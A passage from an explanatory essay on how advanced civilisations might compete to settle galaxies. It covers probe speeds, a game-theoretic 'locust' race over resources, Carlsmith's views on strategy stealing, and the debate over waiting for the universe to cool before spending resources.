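A 1 percent advantage would be overwhelming between neighbours, as the table of handicaps shows. The physics of fast travel makes such an advantage harder to get. If a civilisation makes a fraction $f$ of its stock into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, Sandberg shows that they travel at

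$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. With $f$ at one tenth, the speed is 99.5 percent of $c$. With $f$ at one hundredth, it is 99.995 percent, so using ten times as much stock per probe gains only half a percent.

A patient civilisation would have to match even that gain, but it would have the resources to do so. At the higher speed, one solar system's mass would be enough to send about $10^{18}$ kg of probes to every reachable galaxy, while the heaviest payload Sandberg mentions is 500 tonnes. Beyond some speed, dust and radiation destroy the probes however much energy is available. Once both sides reach that limit, burning whole galaxies no longer makes either faster. Sandberg concludes that rapid settlement needn't waste a significant share of the resources it reaches.

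Even at the speed limit, locusts could still gain by launching more probes, because each extra probe is another chance to arrive first. Suppose each civilisation burns a fixed fraction of what it takes, and new galaxies are divided in proportion to those fractions. This is equivalent to the height race between two plants. Two civilisations that both want to keep their stock would each burn a third, and each would end with a third of all the resources. If one of them instead faced locusts that burn everything, its best reply would be to burn about 41 percent. It would then win 29 percent of the galaxies and end with about 17 percent of all the resources, about half as much as it would have against a rival like itself.

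That loss is heavy but not total, though it would be worse if burning slightly more won far more galaxies. The reason to burn also weakens as galaxies are claimed. Once few unclaimed ones remain, extra probes can win very little, so a civilisation that wants to keep its stock should stop making them.

Carlsmith lists other ways strategy stealing might fail. An agent that refuses to lie or cause suffering has fewer strategies available, and one that takes time to reflect may launch later than one that doesn't. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to prevent locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. They would also have to be in place early, because Hanson's sooners can't be reached once they have left.

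### Waiting for the universe to cool

A civilisation that has claimed all it can might have a reason to keep saving. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is much colder. They start from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. If what a civilisation values depends on computation, such as running simulated minds, the same energy would support far more of it later. The background temperature of space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will eventually fall by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Sandberg writes that using resources too early could therefore waste almost all their value.

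On this view, the best time to spend the stock would be more than a trillion years away, long after the competition for galaxies had ended. The wait would still be finite, because the universe eventually stops cooling. But the stock would have to survive until then, and even a tiny yearly risk of losing it adds up over a trillion years.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a rebuttal in 2019. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and the proposal assumes that this disorder can go only into the cold background of space. But the universe today contains many systems that are far from their maximum disorder. A computer can move its disorder into one of these systems, which uses up one bit of that system's order for each bit erased. This rate doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so waiting doesn't improve it. If the rebuttal is right, a civilisation that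 has finished expanding and can defend its stock doesn't need to wait for space to cool before it starts spending.
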